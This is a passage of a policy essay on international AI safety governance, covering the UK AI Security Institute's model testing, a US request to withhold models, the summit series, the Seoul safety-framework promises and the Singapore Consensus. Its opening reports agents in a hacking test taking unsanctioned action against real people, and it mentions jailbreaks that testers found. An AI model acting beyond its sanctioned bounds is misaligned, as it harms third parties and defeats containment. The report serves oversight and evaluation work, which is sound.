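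AISI has itself had trouble with containment. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the agents' internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most testing by the start of October. The incident weakens AISI's standing to lecture companies about containment, although the institute published the failure.

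### What developers changed

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but the changes companies made in response are better evidence of the tests' value. In September 2025 Anthropic said that it had restructured its safeguards because of one jailbreak that government testers found. OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on ChatGPT Agent's protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes.

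A smaller state helped to cause these changes in safety practice at two leading developers. Both companies employ their own testers, though, and would probably have found some of the flaws anyway. No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of AISI's findings, which would be much stronger evidence of influence.

### Seventeen days without access

On 22 September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that Britain would work towards standards for developing the most capable AI securely. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had reviewed them. The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on the day of Burnham's speech (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

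The White House wanted a US review of American companies' models before the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them, so that it could secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). An American official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

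The White House dropped the request 17 days after the news broke. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites the Telegraph for the reversal but gives no reason for it, so it is hard to say whether British lobbying helped. Two days earlier, President Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents, and the administration may have been becoming more open to oversight in general.

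The official gave nationality as the reason and didn't mention China. As with the June cut-off, the US government was treating American models as national assets, and an ally's safety testers lost out. AISI still published its criticism of GPT-6 Astra while the request was in force.

A British law requiring tests before release would solve only part of the problem. If the US government told Anthropic not to share a model and Britain barred its release without a test, Anthropic could leave Britain out of the launch. British users would then go without the model, and AISI still wouldn't get to test it. The law would be more useful against a developer that was free to share its model but preferred not to.

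Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer AISI to rely less on early access to models. They suggest that it help build a British private testing industry and research ways to verify what AI developers and agents have done. Both efforts would continue even if the United States made another request. But testers who first see a model on release day can only report its dangers once the public has access to it.

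### From Bletchley to New Delhi

AISI was one product of the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the first of a series.

| Summit | Main result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety promises by companies, and statements by governments | Signed | Did not sign |
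| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A broad declaration, with voluntary projects on access and development | Signed | Signed |

Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit over the objections of some British politicians. Getting both China and the United States to sign the Bletchley Declaration was an achievement for Britain, though the declaration required nothing of either government. The summit also started an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, and some leading companies agreed to let governments test their models.

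A network of government testing institutes followed in November 2024. Its members include Britain, the United States, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Kenya and the EU, but not China. It has since dropped "safety" from its title and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on good practice in testing. Members share methods, but they need a company's agreement to give one another access to its unreleased models.

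### The promises made in Seoul

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit, where sixteen companies each promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. In it, each company was to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

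METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, lists the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published one.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published by about the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
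| Published a draft by the deadline and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Not on METR's list in December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Three companies already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so those can't be credited to it. But Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the eight days up to the opening of the Paris summit, and that timing is hard to explain without the deadline. Two smaller states had got several large American companies to publish frameworks for the first time.

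According to METR, nine of the 12 frameworks define abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need new protections. Only six (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) give conditions for halting both development and deployment, although every signatory had promised to stop in the extreme case. Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks focus more on risks in particular uses than on catastrophes.

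The companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty. Inflection's failure hardly matters, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff before the summit and it had largely stopped competing. Zhipu's matters more, because it was the only company from mainland China to sign in Seoul and its GLM-5.2 was among the leading open-weight models in AISI's hacking tests. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never signed. The Seoul promises therefore worked best on American companies and did little to reassure anyone worried about a careless Chinese rival.

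The idea of a safety framework came from METR in 2023, not from a government. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* then encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Britain and South Korea helped turn the practice of three companies into something closer to an industry norm, which probably made it easier for lawmakers to codify. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice now call for such frameworks. But a company can still weaken its framework after publishing it, as Anthropic did when it retreated from its promise to pause.

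### Why safety slid down the agenda

The change shows in the summits' names. Bletchley was the AI Safety Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. The US government later dropped "safety" from its own institute's name, and by October 2026 AISI was calling the US institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

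Each host wanted something different. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. India wanted AI to help poorer countries develop. Far more governments care about getting access to AI than about dangers that may come from a few foreign laboratories, so as the summits grew, it made sense for hosts to talk about access.

The change of government in Washington also mattered. Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain also declined, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. In New Delhi, Kratsios said the United States rejected global governance of AI altogether, but the United States did sign the declaration there, which required little of it.

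Chatham House (2026) gives a bleaker explanation. It argues that coordination is nearly impossible at present because the United States and China put national advantage first, while middle powers struggle with a widening gap in AI capacity. It advises governments to prepare now what they would propose after an AI crisis. The Seoul promises suggest this is a little too gloomy, since a summit could still influence companies without persuading the American or Chinese government. But no later summit has produced a comparable promise about catastrophic risks. In New Delhi, companies committed to sharing data on how people use AI and to testing models in more languages.

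Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has about six million people and no frontier developer, but both the United States and China talk to it. In 2023 it worked with the US government to match its AI testing framework to the American one. In 2024 it began a regular dialogue with China on digital policy, including AI.

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for research in three areas: better ways to assess a system's risks, to build systems that reliably do what their designers intend, and to monitor and stop systems once they are in use.

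The document also considers what research rivals could share without giving away an advantage. It compares them to aircraft makers, which compete for customers but exchange safety information because a crash hurts them all. Better ways to measure a dangerous ability might qualify, but a method for making a model more obedient might not, because it could also help build a better product or weapon.

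Max Tegmark, an American physicist who helped organise the meeting, told WIRED that Singaporeans knew they would not build human-level AI themselves and that "they will have it done to them". That describes a small state's interest in the subject well. But the Consensus is an agreement between researchers, so it doesn't oblige governments to fund the work or companies to use it. No developer has publicly traced a change in its models to the Consensus.

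Singapore has also helped lead joint tests by the network of institutes. In one, testers checked models' safeguards in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili, and found them somewhat weaker outside English. In another, published in July 2025, Singapore led the work on AI agents that leak sensitive information or help with fraud, while Britain led the work on hacking. Through these exercises, several countries learn to test models in comparable ways. They can also find problems that a laboratory in San Francisco may miss because few of its staff speak the languages being tested.

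### Tran's theory of swing states

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that countries like Singapore can get real power from their position between the United States and China. Because large models are hard to explain, governments have to trust procedures, such as audits, certificates and disclosure rules. When the two powers can't verify each other's claims, a capable country that both trust can certify those claims and translate between them. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and describes three strategies for them.

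South Korea depends on China to buy its chips and on the United States for security, so it delays, avoids irreversible choices and bargains for exceptions. Singapore works with each power on particular tasks without joining either side. India mediates between norms by persuading other countries to see a problem the way it does.

The first part of the theory fits AISI well. AISI's testers don't need to understand a model's inner workings to show that it can complete a cyberattack, and companies take the results seriously because they trust the testers. But Britain is a close American ally, so a country can have this kind of influence without swinging between the powers.

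The theory fits Singapore less well. Tran points to the country's data centres, undersea cables and 2019 AI governance framework, which industry groups have adopted. Singapore has influenced its neighbours, whose regional guide to AI governance draws on that framework, but Tran does not name any decision in Washington or Beijing that Singapore changed. No frontier developer needs a Singaporean certificate to release a model, and the United States and China set up their incident channel without a broker.

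Singapore's standing has not protected its access to AI either. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed sorting countries into tiers for buying AI chips and left Singapore out of the top tier. The June 2026 order cut off Singaporeans from Anthropic's models along with everyone else. Singapore was an early member of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that had grown to 24 signatories by Brookings' count. Membership may be useful, but it makes Singapore look less like a neutral broker.

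South Korea got something more tangible when its chipmakers won American waivers that let them keep supplying their Chinese factories with US equipment. The waivers protected trade but did nothing for AI safety. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the Biden rule as a gain, but the Trump administration scrapped the rule before companies had to comply with it.

India is the best case for the theory because it shows that a country without a frontier developer can change what the world discusses. The case is awkward for safety advocates because India helped move the discussion away from catastrophic risk. Tran argues that India used its G20 presidency in 2023 to shift discussion from precaution and security towards development and inclusion. He expected the New Delhi summit to extend this shift, and it did.

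Tran acknowledges that the paper offers no complete causal theory and covers only three chosen cases. Its coverage of companies is also limited, which is a large gap because the most useful changes so far have come from AISI's direct dealings with developers.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to civilian AI. The panel summarises evidence without recommending policy. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Assembly chose Geneva for the first dialogue, in July 2026, and New York for the second.

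Countries not invited to Bletchley can take part in these talks, and poorer governments without their own testers can use the panel's reports. But the panel can't inspect a model, and the dialogue produces a non-binding summary by its chairs. Since the United States opposes the panel, American developers are under little pressure to give it anything they haven't already published.

### Could Britain organise the others?

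Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. AISI has begun to do so through a partnership with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. If several countries shared the work, one could specialise in biological risks and another in testing AI agents, and each would need fewer experts, who are scarce.

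Asking for access together is more difficult. A joint request from Britain, Germany, Japan and Australia would be harder for Washington to refuse than a British one, but granting it would expose unreleased models to more foreign officials, a concern the White House raised in September. The group might do better to nominate one trusted institute to see the models and pass on its findings.

In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, whose members include the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use the position to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but says this would need the support of both powers. If the Trump administration still wants the G20 to stay out of governing AI, Britain and Switzerland could use their meetings to repeat what worked in Seoul and ask named companies for a specific promise with a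 deadline. This time they should try to get DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to sign.
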